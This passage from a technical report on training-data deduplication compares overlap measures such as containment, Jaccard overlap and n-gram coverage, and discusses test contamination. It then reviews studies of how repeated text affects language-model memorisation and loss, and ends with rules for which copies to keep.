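Suppose a pamphlet has 100 distinct sentences, a library's collection has 10,000, and 80 sentences are in both. The pamphlet's containment in the collection is 80%, but the collection's containment in the pamphlet is only 0.8%. The Jaccard overlap is 80/10,020, also about 0.8%, which does not show that the pamphlet is largely redundant. A report of containment therefore has to state which source is in the denominator.

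Sampling by hash works here too, because a sentence that occurs in both sources is selected from both or from neither. If the builder instead draws a separate 1% sample from each source, a sentence that occurs once in each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in both samples, and the containment estimate is about 100 times too low.

### Overlaps between four English sources

Luís and colleagues counted the distinct sentences shared by each pair of their English sources. The percentages below are relative to the number of distinct sentences in each source.

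| A and B | Shared sentences | Share of A | Share of B | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and EU law | 28,130 | 0.025% | 0.35% | 0.023% |
| Wikipedia and books | 145,199 | 0.13% | 0.070% | 0.045% |
| arXiv and Wikipedia | 46,531 | 0.0083% | 0.041% | 0.0069% |
| arXiv and books | 63,747 | 0.011% | 0.031% | 0.0083% |
| arXiv and EU law | 5,448 | 0.00098% | 0.067% | 0.00096% |
| Books and EU law | 4,665 | 0.0023% | 0.058% | 0.0022% |

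Wikipedia shares five times as many sentences with the books as with EU law, but the highest containment in the table is that of EU law in Wikipedia. Wikipedia has 14 times as many distinct sentences as EU law, so the containment of EU law in Wikipedia is 14 times that of Wikipedia in EU law. Even if every sentence of EU law were in Wikipedia, Wikipedia's containment in EU law and the Jaccard overlap would both be only 7.1%.

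All the overlaps are tiny, partly because the team did not normalise the text. They note that line and page breaks interrupt sentences in the plain-text books. If those breaks stayed in the stored text, a quotation that runs over two lines in a book would not match the same quotation in Wikipedia. Garbled PDF text would also reduce arXiv's overlaps.

### Checking the published counts

The diagonal of the published table, where each source is compared with itself, counts every occurrence of a sentence, although the caption describes the entries as distinct sentences. Containment calculated from the diagonal is therefore too low. For EU law, dividing 28,130 by the diagonal entry of 24.1 million gives 0.12%, but the right denominator is the 8.1 million distinct sentences that the team lists elsewhere.

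The counts are also inconsistent. The separate counts of distinct sentences in the four sources add up to 886,359,554, while the team reports 885,946,972 for all English text together. The difference of 412,582 should come from sentences that appear in more than one source and are therefore counted more than once in the sum. But the shared sentences listed for all six pairs add up to only 293,720.

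The excess cannot be larger than the sum of the pair counts. A sentence in two sources adds one to each, a sentence in three adds two to the excess and three to the sum, and a sentence in all four adds three to the excess and six to the sum. The team found 2,873 sentences in all four sources, so the pair counts allow an excess of at most 285,101. At least 127,000 of the excess is therefore unexplained by the table.

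The four sources account for all but 50 of the 1.15 billion English sentence occurrences, and those 50 belong to six extra documents. So the error is in the distinct counts, the shared counts or both. One possible cause is that several processes loaded the arXiv papers at once, and two could add the same new sentence at the same moment. The team later removed these duplicates, but any count made before then would be too high.

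The Portuguese figures also seem to disagree, but documents from outside the two sources can explain the difference. With only two sources, the excess should equal the number of shared sentences, but it is 3,257 and the table lists 8,600. The Portuguese total also includes seven documents from neither source, with 9,064 sentences. If 5,343 of those sentences are distinct and appear in neither source, the numbers agree exactly. Extra documents can't explain the English discrepancy, because they make the combined total larger and the excess smaller.

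An error of 127,000 is 0.014% of the distinct sentences, far too small to affect the recurring shares within each source. But it is 43% of the total overlap between pairs of sources, so the overlaps are only rough estimates. Even if the true overlaps were twice as large, no source would share even 1% of its distinct sentences with another.

### Copies and stock phrases

Luís and colleagues give no examples of the shared sentences, but 2,873 of them occur in all four sources. These are almost certainly stock phrases, headings or fragments cut off by the sentence splitter, since they appear in legislation, research papers, an encyclopaedia and novels. They make up 62% of the overlap between EU law and books and 53% of the overlap between EU law and arXiv, but only 10% of the overlap between EU law and Wikipedia and 2% of the overlap between Wikipedia and books.

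The overlaps with Wikipedia could therefore include more real copying, such as quotations from out-of-copyright books. They may also include many names, since both Wikipedia and EU law are full of lists, and a sentence splitter can treat a list entry as a sentence. The positions of the matches would help to tell these apart, because three consecutive shared sentences, in the same order in both sources, are much better evidence of copying than three scattered ones.

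Probability offers another test. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, used it on passages that psychologists give to volunteers to measure how fast people read. They wanted to know whether the passages had leaked into two training corpora, the Pile and OpenWebText. For each passage they found the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. They then estimated the run's probability, p, with a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. In a corpus of n words, the chance that the run appears at least once by accident is

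1 − (1 − p)^n.

A run counted as evidence of copying if it had less than a 5% chance of appearing in the corpus by coincidence. For the Pile, a run's probability p has to be below about 3 × 10^−13. For OpenWebText, which is much smaller, the limit is about 10^−11. A phrase with a probability of 10^−12 would therefore count as evidence of copying in OpenWebText but not in the Pile.

Oh and colleagues found little leakage. Only one of the five collections had passages that appeared in full in both corpora, and most of those passages occurred fewer than ten times in each. The method's weakness is its reliance on a model to supply p. Their model was trained on news text, so it would probably underestimate p for stock phrases in law or physics and make them look like copies.

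### Overlap without sentence boundaries

Sentence hashing misses a quotation that starts in the middle of a sentence. Other measures avoid this by computing how much of a text consists of runs of words that also occur in a corpus.

In *Koala*, Vu, He and colleagues (2023) built a search index over eleven collections of training text, after removing near-duplicates from each. Their k-gram hit ratio is the share of a text's runs of k words that occur at least t times in the corpus. One of their examples uses counts totalled across the eleven collections for "plastic bags floating in the ocean", an answer from OpenBookQA, a school science test.

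| Length of run | Occurrences of each run | Hit ratio, t = 1 | Hit ratio, t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 74, 133 and 3,561 | 100% | 67% |
| 5 words | 57 and 18 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 words | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The whole answer appears ten times, but that is weak evidence that the test leaked, because people writing about pollution could easily produce the phrase without having seen the test.

Vu and colleagues also report that over a quarter of the OpenBookQA answers appear almost in full at least 100 times in the corpora, and they describe these matches as 15 to 20 words long. Those lengths are probably in characters, because they give the average answer length as 20, while the answer about plastic bags, which is not short, has only six words and 34 characters. If so, a typical match is only three or four words long, and many phrases of that length would recur in any large corpus, even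 one that didn't contain the test.

Small changes affect verbatim coverage less than they affect the hit ratio. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) defines coverage as the share of a work's words that lie in at least one run of N or more words that also occurs in the corpus. Suppose a 20-word text differs from a copy in the corpus only in its tenth word. Five of its 16 five-word runs contain the changed word, so the hit ratio is 11/16, or 69%. Coverage at N = 5 is 19/20, or 95%. At N = 10 it drops to 50%, because the nine words before the change are too short a run to count.

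Jha and colleagues applied the measure to 50 books and more than 4,600 songs from the American charts. They wanted to find the text that a developer would need to deal with if asked to stop a model from reproducing a song. Coverage of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a mixture of text used in the later training of Olmo 3 is 94.2% at five words and 56.4% at 25. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Across the material they searched, the song's words appeared in a Python program, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich, as well as on lyrics pages.

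A match between two texts does not show which came first. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" came out after the cut-off date of the same corpus, yet it has about 20% coverage at seven words because it quotes a poem from 1910. Short matches are also common. Of the works in the study, 98.6% share at least one run of five words with the corpus, so coverage at N = 5 is weak evidence of copying unless it is high. Because the matching is exact, the count can also be too low.

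### Wikipedia text inside and outside Wikipedia

In *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018) searched for reused passages, allowing for small changes in wording. They compared the 4.2 million articles of English Wikipedia with each other and with 591 million web pages, a tenth of Common Crawl. Their program first ruled out most pairs of documents using short hashes, which similar passages tend to share. It then ranked the remaining pairs by the words they had in common. In the highest-ranked pairs, it looked for runs of three shared words and joined nearby runs into longer passages.

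They found 110 million cases of reuse inside Wikipedia and 1.6 million in the web sample. Both numbers are probably too low, because the first stage kept only 66% of the cases found by fully comparing 1,000 long articles with all the others.

The count of 110 million cases makes reuse look more common than it is, because each case is a pair of passages. If 1,000 articles on villages share a template, they form 499,500 pairs. A single template shared by about 14,800 articles would be enough to produce all 110 million. The cases involve only 360,000 articles, or 9% of Wikipedia, which is a better measure of how widespread the reuse is.

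Most of it is what Alshomary and colleagues call structure reuse, where articles have the same wording but different facts. Their example is two articles on Polish villages, each giving the village's district, county and distance from the regional capital. In content reuse, an editor has copied the facts too, and the copies can later come to differ. Two articles on teeth share a passage on teething, but one gives the age when the first baby teeth appear as around six months and the other as eight.

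The team's automatic rules labelled 87% of the cases as structure reuse, and all 100 of these that the team checked were labelled correctly. Of 100 cases labelled as content reuse, only 57 were labelled correctly, which suggests about 8 million real cases of content reuse.

The web figure needs similar care, because the 1.6 million cases come from only about 15,000 pages on 4,898 sites, yet involve a million Wikipedia articles. A page that copies one village article will also match the articles on other villages, which probably explains the difference. The team assumed that nearly all the copying was from Wikipedia, since Wikipedia discourages its editors from copying other sites. The word "Wikipedia" is missing from 94% of the pages, so searching a crawl for credits to Wikipedia would miss most of the copies.

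### Test questions in training text

Developers who want to know how much of a test is in the training data need the test's containment in the corpus. The corpus's containment in the test is useless here, because it is negligible for any large corpus, even one that contains the whole test.

Lee and colleagues' figures for held-back text in C4 and RealNews are of this kind. The table adds their other two datasets and compares each held-back portion, known as the validation set, with the training examples themselves.

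| Dataset | Training examples with a near-duplicate in training | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 0.72% |

The columns are similar because a validation set is usually a small random slice of the dataset. If an example in the slice has a near-copy, that copy is almost certainly in the much larger training portion. This overlap therefore comes from repetition already in the dataset, and removing near-duplicates before splitting would prevent most of it.

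The matching rule matters as much between two sources as within one. Lee and colleagues cite a 13.2% overlap between LM1B's test and training text, measured by the developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. That measurement used shared runs of eight words, so it also picked up common phrases.

Test sets from outside the corpus need a different measure, because a short question can sit inside a very long page. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* measures the share of a test item's distinct 13-token runs that also appear in a training document. A 50-token question has 38 such runs. If a 5,000-token page contains the whole question, the share is 100% but the Jaccard overlap is under 1%, so a search for documents with high Jaccard overlap would miss the pair.

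Reflection removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of any test item's 13-token runs. For the 50-token question, that means 12 runs, or a matching passage of 24 tokens. Zhao and colleagues used a stricter rule, a single shared run of 13 tokens, which removed 0.4% of the tokens in their pool. A strict rule produces more false alarms, since a page may share 13 tokens with a test only because both quote the same source. According to Lee and colleagues, GPT-3's developers used a similar rule and flagged up to 90% of their tests as possibly contaminated. Neither rule can find a question of fewer than 13 tokens.

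*What's In My Big Data?* looked for 82 tests in four corpora. It counted a test item as present if one document contained all the item's input texts, and it used only tests with at least two inputs, because two texts are less likely to meet in one document by accident. For 67 of the tests, no corpus contained as much as 5% of the items. Some of the others had very different results from corpus to corpus:

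| Test | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (picking the likelier cause or effect) | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 100% |
| RTE (judging whether one text implies another) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 67.5% |
| WiC (judging whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 64.4% | 49.4% | 18.6% | 60.2% |
| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 29.3% | 30.4% | 32.2% | 58.2% |

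COPA's 100% could come from a single file, because containment does not depend on how many copies the corpus has. The WiC figures may reflect web copies of dictionary entries rather than copies of the test, because WiC's sentences come from dictionaries and one entry can contain both sentences of an item.

### Comparing whole corpora

*What's In My Big Data?* also compared entire corpora by hashing the full text of each document. Half the distinct documents in RedPajama are also in C4, which RedPajama's builders used as a source. RedPajama has about 690 million distinct documents and C4 has 365 million, so well over 90% of C4 must be in RedPajama.

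Exact matching of whole documents can find little or no overlap between closely related corpora. The English part of mC4 draws on all the crawl data behind C4 and more, so it should contain most of C4's pages. Yet the two share only about 1.6 million documents, which is 0.04% of mC4 and less than half a percent of C4. The study suggests that the builders formatted the text differently. The scientific corpora peS2o and S2ORC have no identical documents, even though peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC. Comparing sentences would probably reveal more overlap, since a changed heading alters the hash of only one sentence.

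The same study compared how often each corpus uses its most common words, and found that OSCAR was the most similar to the others on average. This comparison measures similarity in subject and style, so two newspapers could have almost the same word frequencies without sharing a sentence.

Researchers can also match documents by web address. *RefinedGAW* compares pages from German universities with FineWeb2's German text. Of the German-language web pages in the collection, 6.2% have an address that is also in FineWeb2, and 11.3% have a possible near-duplicate there according to a MinHash search. For PDFs, compared with the FinePDFs collection, the figures are 16.9% by address and 15.6% by MinHash. Address matching can link two different versions of a page, and it misses text that moved to another address. The MinHash figures are also approximate, because the researchers counted candidate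 pairs without checking each one.

The 11.3% fell to 5.1% when the researchers included pages in every language in the denominator, because FineWeb2's German text can hardly match a page in English. They also measured only the share of the university collection that appears in FineWeb2's German part. That part has six times as many tokens, so the share of it that appears in the university collection is probably much smaller.

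### Which source keeps a shared text

When a program finds the same text in two sources and removes one copy, the rule for choosing which copy to remove affects how much each source seems to contribute.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* pools seven collections of Arabic text, mostly from the web, and removes near-duplicates, which cuts the total from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion. This step keeps 93.8% of the documents from ArabicWeb24, but only between 53% and 65% of those from each of five other collections. The study takes the high rate as a sign that ArabicWeb24 contains text that the others lack.

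But the program keeps whichever copy it reads first. If two sources were identical and had no internal repeats, the one it read first would have a survival rate of 100% and the other 0%. ArabicWeb24's rate could therefore reflect its place in the reading order as much as its content. Containment does not depend on which copy the program deletes.

The study also treats overlap as a sign of quality, reasoning that several teams with different filters all kept the same page. About 30% of the Arabic tokens left after deduplication are in documents that came from at least two sources. The argument is weaker when one source is built from another. CulturaX, for example, merges OSCAR and mC4, so it probably inherited a large part of the 9 billion tokens it shares with the C4 collection.

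Other builders choose the order deliberately. Reflection ranks its sources, and when two documents match, its program usually removes the one from the lower-ranked source, though document quality and a fixed tie-breaking rule also affect the choice. Lee and colleagues kept the copy in the test or validation set and deleted the one in the training set, which removes the leak without changing the test. For midtraining, a later stage that uses more specialised text, Zhao and colleagues removed material that the pretraining pool already contained.

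The ranking matters most when builders plan to train on some sources more than once. For example, a builder might remove duplicates and then triple the weight of Wikipedia. If deduplication kept the web copy of an article and deleted Wikipedia's, the model will see that article once instead of three times. *K2-V2* describes deduplicating all sources together and then repeating chosen ones, which gives the intended weights only if the chosen sources kept their copies.

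A corpus builder can check how much the order of sources matters by running duplicate removal twice, the second time with the order reversed. If a source keeps 90% of its documents in one run and 50% in the other, it shares at least 40% of its documents with the rest of the pool.

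## What repeated text does to a trained model

Repeated text affects a trained model in two main ways. The model may reproduce the text word for word, and it may become worse at predicting text it has never seen. Researchers measure the second effect by giving the model text kept out of training and recording the probability p it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower values are better.

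### Copying before and after deduplication

Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). One trained on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate pages, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. They did not test removing repeated sentences individually. Each model made about two full passes, or epochs, through its data.

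The team then had each model generate 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt, and counted the tokens that lay in 50-token runs copied word for word from the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | Copied tokens after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

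Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch but only 6 to 9 after two, partly because the deduplicated models copied more by then. A second epoch is a form of repetition, since the model sees every passage at least twice. The measure ignores copied runs of under 50 tokens, so a model could reproduce thousands of ordinary sentences and still score zero.

Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and it sometimes made them better. On Wikipedia articles, removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points, while smaller models that differed only in their random initialisation varied by about 1 point. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse on held-out C4 pages that had a near-duplicate in the original training data, where the original model could rely on what it had memorised.

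### Altered copies also count

A model can memorise a passage from copies that are not quite identical. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much each altered copy contributes. They generated 100-token passages and flipped a coin for each one to decide whether to include it, along with a set of altered copies, in further training of an existing model. They then tested how reliably they could tell from the model's output probabilities which passages it had trained on.

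They repeated this with exact copies to see how many would make the passages equally easy to detect. If ten altered copies have the same effect as five exact ones, each altered copy is worth 0.5. They found these values:

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of each copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between runs of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
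| Whole passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Paraphrases add little to this kind of memorisation because it depends mostly on wording. GPT-4o's paraphrases had the highest value and also kept the most of the original, about 73 tokens in 100. Replacing ten tokens with random ones instead of plausible ones damages the meaning, but it lowered the value only from 0.65 to 0.54.

Shilov and colleagues then looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies and searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions. They estimated from this sample that each passage had, on average, 3,000 more copies with about ten token edits. If each altered copy has 0.6 to 0.8 times the effect of an exact copy, and the effects add up, these would have as much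 effect as 1,800 to 2,400 more exact copies. One group of altered copies came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share a template. Removing exact 50-token repeats would still leave thousands of altered copies per passage.

The study did not test single sentences. Changing one name in a 25-token sentence alters only 4% of its tokens, so if the same proportions held for single sentences, the altered sentence would count for well over half as much as an exact copy.

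### Copies relative to the size of the corpus

How many copies a model needs to memorise a text depends on how much other text it is trained on. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted texts into a web corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random for each text. The texts included book passages, biographies, chats, test questions and short paraphrases, such as one of two versions of a headline. It trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

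The models memorised a text better when the same number of copies appeared in the smaller corpus. Adding other data can therefore reduce memorisation of a sensitive text, such as a password. This helps less with web boilerplate, because a crawl five times as large will probably contain many more copies of the same notice. In separate runs with the texts inserted during only part of the training, models could forget a text they stopped seeing.

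The inserted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not measurably reduce the models' general ability. Repetition can therefore create a privacy problem at levels too low to affect general ability.

### The most harmful number of copies

Larger amounts of repetition hurt performance, to a degree that depends on how the repeated tokens are distributed. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once, and the other 10% came from a small sample of the corpus repeated many times. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, which raised its loss to about that of a model half its size.

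Both fewer and more repeats did less damage. The researchers suspect that the model gains little by memorising a sample repeated only a few times, while a sample repeated many thousands of times is so small that memorising it takes up little capacity. In between, the model can memorise the sample, but doing so uses a large part of its capacity.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training budgets in proportion to model size, as is now standard. They used whole documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, repeated them exactly, and again gave them 10% of the tokens. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters. The loss again peaked at an intermediate number of copies:

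| Parameters | Most harmful number of copies | Size of the repeated pool | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 344 million | about 155 | 4.5 million tokens | 33% |

The last column compares each model with one trained without repeats. At the worst setting, the larger model only reached the loss that a run without repeats would have reached with 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, only about 10% of the compute would have been wasted, so they must have harmed the model. The loss rose by only 1.0% to 4.2% across the experiments, but loss falls slowly as compute grows, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. The team fitted that relationship to only six runs, so they treat the percentages as rough estimates and the peak as the reliable finding.

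The most harmful number of copies falls as models grow. With N for the number of parameters, the team's fitted formula is

most harmful number of copies = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96).

The formula gives about seven copies for a model with 8 billion parameters and about two for one with 30 billion. If the trend held, even documents with a handful of copies would be a serious problem for large models. But these models are 23 and 87 times larger than any in the experiment, and for still larger ones the formula gives less than one copy, which is impossible. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore warn against using it for exact predictions at that scale.

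### Repeating good text on purpose

Builders who filter web text strictly may not have enough left to train a large model, and then they must either repeat the good text or add worse text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared these options for DCLM-baseline, which is roughly the best tenth of a larger web corpus according to a quality classifier. They repeated the whole dataset up to ten times.

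Each model in the table has 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens in total, so a model trained for ten epochs saw only 25 billion different tokens. The scores are averages over 22 tasks. Weight decay continually pulls the parameters towards zero during training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its data.

| Epochs | Score with standard weight decay | Score with the best weight decay tested |
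|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Ten epochs on the filtered data, with the best setting, gave better results than one epoch on the larger corpus. Fresh text of the same quality was better than repeated text at every level, but training for two epochs lowered the score by less than 1%.

In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated collections of text on particular subjects between one and seven times and filled the rest of the training budget with web text. The loss on new text about the same subject was lowest after five or six repeats for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Subjects with a lower loss, whose text is easier to predict, generally benefited from more repeats.

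Those figures show when repeated text is better than ordinary web text, a lower standard than matching fresh text on the same subject. In a second comparison, the team kept the number of subject tokens constant and replaced fresh text with repeats. Four repeats of mathematics text were almost as good as four times as much fresh mathematics text, but Wikipedia text was clearly worse than fresh text beyond two repeats.

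Other estimates are higher. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), an Apple study of more than 2,000 training runs, found that models could reuse a scarce collection 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mixture was ordinary text. It also found that the best number of repeats depends on the size of the scarce collection. Li and colleagues found that size had almost no effect, possibly because they tested only collections that made up between 2.5% and 10% of the training budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that when a model trains only on repeated data, the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats and is greater for larger models and smaller datasets.

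### Duplicates in meaning

Larger models may also treat documents as duplicates when they share a meaning but not wording. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 English web texts with those of altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it pushes a model's parameters. In weaker models, a translation's gradient was often no closer to the original's than an unrelated English text's was. In more capable models, it was much closer, so training on the translation would change the model in much the same way as training on the original again.

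The team estimates the effective number of documents with this formula:

effective documents = n / (1 + a(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of different meanings they express, and a, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similarly the model treats two versions of the same meaning. Suppose a corpus has a million documents drawn at random from a million equally common meanings. For a model with a = 0.1, this corpus is equivalent to 909,000 independent documents. For a better model, with a = 1, it is equivalent to only 500,000.

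The evidence that duplicates in meaning harm large models is indirect. The team could train only models with up to 344 million parameters, which were too small to recognise such duplicates. They therefore used exact copies of whole documents as a worst-case substitute, drawing them from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. A small pool did little harm to the smallest models but raised the loss of larger ones, and the effect grew with model size.

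Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases added little to memorisation, but this need not contradict the gradient results. Their test measured whether a model had stored particular wording, while the gradients measure what a text teaches a model. A model could learn the same facts from two paraphrases without being able to recite either. Model size may also matter. Shilov's team used small models that had already completed their main training, and they say that larger models trained from scratch might memorise meaning more.

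### Why some repetition may help

Some repetition in the training text may help a model learn from its context, for example by following a pattern in a prompt without any change to its parameters. This ability depends partly on induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a ninth that it had to label. On three realistic image collections, the model learned to look up labels in the sequence only when exact copies of the ninth image were among the first eight. On a simpler collection of handwritten characters, one copy was enough. They argue that ordinary text already contains this kind of repetition, since many words and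 phrases recur. They also report that *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repetition speeds up the formation of induction heads.

Hernandez and colleagues found almost the opposite. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats at the most harmful rate, their models were no better at continuing a repeated paragraph than models a third of their size, although on ordinary text they performed like models only about 15% smaller. The repeats also damaged induction heads. The results probably differ because Bratulić's team put the copies in the same sequence, so the model could succeed by looking back at the earlier copy, while Hernandez's team spread them across the training run, so the model could predict a repeated text from memory. A corpus builder might therefore keep a sentence that recurs within one document, such as a chorus, even while deleting copies of it in other documents.

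The number of copies of a document can also indicate its quality. Fang and colleagues drew samples of 138 billion tokens from the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-baseline, which still contains many duplicates, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample. A random sample scored 44.4 on the 22 tasks. It contained few duplicates, but documents with many copies were more likely to be selected. When the team removed near-duplicates first, so that every document had an equal chance, the score fell to 41.7. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates gave 45.8, even though this discarded over 96% of the documents. The random sample did slightly better on MMLU, a test of exam questions, though.

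Keeping the copies did not help. A sample that kept whole groups of duplicates scored only 34.1. The number of copies is still useful, so a builder should record how often a text occurs before deleting the extras.

Repeated text can also carry facts that a builder wants the model to know. Li and colleagues cite work showing that a model may fail to learn a subject at all if it makes up too little of the training mixture. Lee and colleagues point out that credits to an author or source are often repeated across documents, so deleting repeated passages could remove the credit and leave the content.

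### Why the results differ

The main studies of repetition used different designs:

| Study | What it repeated | Number of repeats | Training tokens per parameter | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | A sample of the corpus | From a few to many thousands | 125 for the 800-million-parameter model | Fresh text of the same kind |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | Whole documents | Up to 20,000 | 5 to 80 | Fresh text of the same kind |
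| Fang and colleagues | A whole filtered dataset | Up to 10 | 20 in the runs tabulated above | More text of lower average quality |
| Li and colleagues | A collection on one subject | Up to 7 | Over 100 | General web text |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the last column. Repeated text can be worse than fresh text of the same kind but better than the web text that would otherwise replace it.

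The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues argue that earlier studies gave models of different sizes the same amount of data, which makes larger models overfit sooner. In their experiments, the best number of repeats fell with model size under that design, but rose slightly when the training budget grew in proportion to the model. The fixed amount of data could explain the results of Hernandez's team, who gave every model 100 billion tokens. It does not explain the results of Chudnovsky's team, which Li's team includes among the earlier studies. Chudnovsky's team did scale the budget with the model, and the most harmful number of copies still fell from 1,400 to 155 as model size increased.

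The two findings can both be true, because the worst number of repetitions, which is in the hundreds, can fall while the best number, which is under ten, rises. They would conflict only if Chudnovsky's trend continued to models with billions of parameters. There is some evidence against this. When Li's team replaced fresh mathematics with text repeated up to four times, the loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed at any model size they tested.

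Training settings also affect how much repetition harms a model. Fang's team roughly halved the damage from training for ten epochs by doubling the weight decay. Li's team found that models tolerated more repeats when the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, stayed high for longer. A limit on repetition that suits one training recipe may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

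### Evidence on single sentences

Almost none of this evidence isolates single sentences. One partial exception is Lee and colleagues' comparison using Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on the single sentences of LM1B. Its perplexity was 10.1 on test sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on those without one. Repetition probably accounts for much of the gap, but sentences that recur may also be easier to predict in the first place. The comparison also does not test whether the repeats made the model worse at anything else.

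The short paraphrases that Wei and colleagues tested are closer to a controlled test, because they chose the number of copies at random. But they inserted each copy as a separate document, whereas a repeated sentence on the web usually has different text around it each time. Their check on general ability also covered all the inserted texts together. Wang and colleagues trained models on text after removing repeated lines, sentences and paragraphs, but they compared rules for keeping copies and did not isolate the effect of sentences.

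The results for documents may not carry over to sentences. When a model sees a whole document again, it can use everything it memorised about the opening to predict the rest. When it sees a repeated 25-token sentence on an otherwise new page, it has to recognise the sentence from its first few words. This suggests that a repeated sentence does less harm than a repeated document with the same number of copies. But repeated sentences are much more common. They make up 57.1% of the text in Wang's corpus, nearly six times the share of repeated tokens in the experiment by Chudnovsky and colleagues.

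A direct test would place the same sentences in 1, 3, 10, 100 or 1,000 otherwise different documents while keeping their share of the training tokens constant. It would measure how often the model recites them and how well it predicts new text. Running the test at several model sizes would show whether sentences with only two to four copies become more harmful as models grow.

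## Deciding which copies to keep

Once builders have counted the repeats, they need a retention rule, which fixes how many copies of each sentence stay in the corpus. Some rules delete every copy of a common line. Others keep one copy, keep several copies of the rarer sentences, or leave the text alone and change how often the model sees it. Choosing the rule is one step in a longer procedure:

1. Remove duplicate and near-duplicate documents across the whole corpus.
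2. Split the remaining text into sentences or lines and count each one over the whole corpus.
3. Read a sample from each frequency band, such as 2–4 copies, 5–20, 21–1,000 and more than 1,000.
4. Choose a retention rule.
5. Delete the surplus copies and keep a log of what went.
6. Reread a sample of the documents that lost text.
7. Train small models on the corpus with and without the deletions and compare them.

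Near-duplicate documents are removed before repeated sentences because sentence rules handle recrawled pages badly. Suppose Common Crawl captured a page six times, and its owner changed one line before the last capture. If a builder keeps one copy of each line, the first capture stays whole, the next four become empty, and the sixth shrinks to the changed line. Removing near-duplicate documents first would have left one complete page. FineWeb's developers tested keeping one copy of each line while the corpus still contained copies from different crawls, and Wang and colleagues note that models trained on those versions did worse than models trained on the ordinary one. The remaining copies may explain that result.

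For the third step, about 100 sentences from each band are enough to tell a band of menus from a band of quotations. If 5 of the 100 are worth keeping, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. Whoever reads the sample should see each sentence with the text around it.

### Keeping one copy or none

The simplest rule is to keep one copy of each repeated unit. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, applied this rule to paragraphs and removed 18.7% of them, including empty ones. This step came last because missing paragraphs can distort the results of programs that analyse a document's content.

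C4's builders looked for runs of three sentences that occurred more than once and kept one copy of each. Lee and colleagues describe this step as hashing paragraphs. The rule keeps every copy of a quotation of one or two sentences, because the sentences around it differ from page to page, but it keeps only one copy of a repeated notice of three or more sentences.

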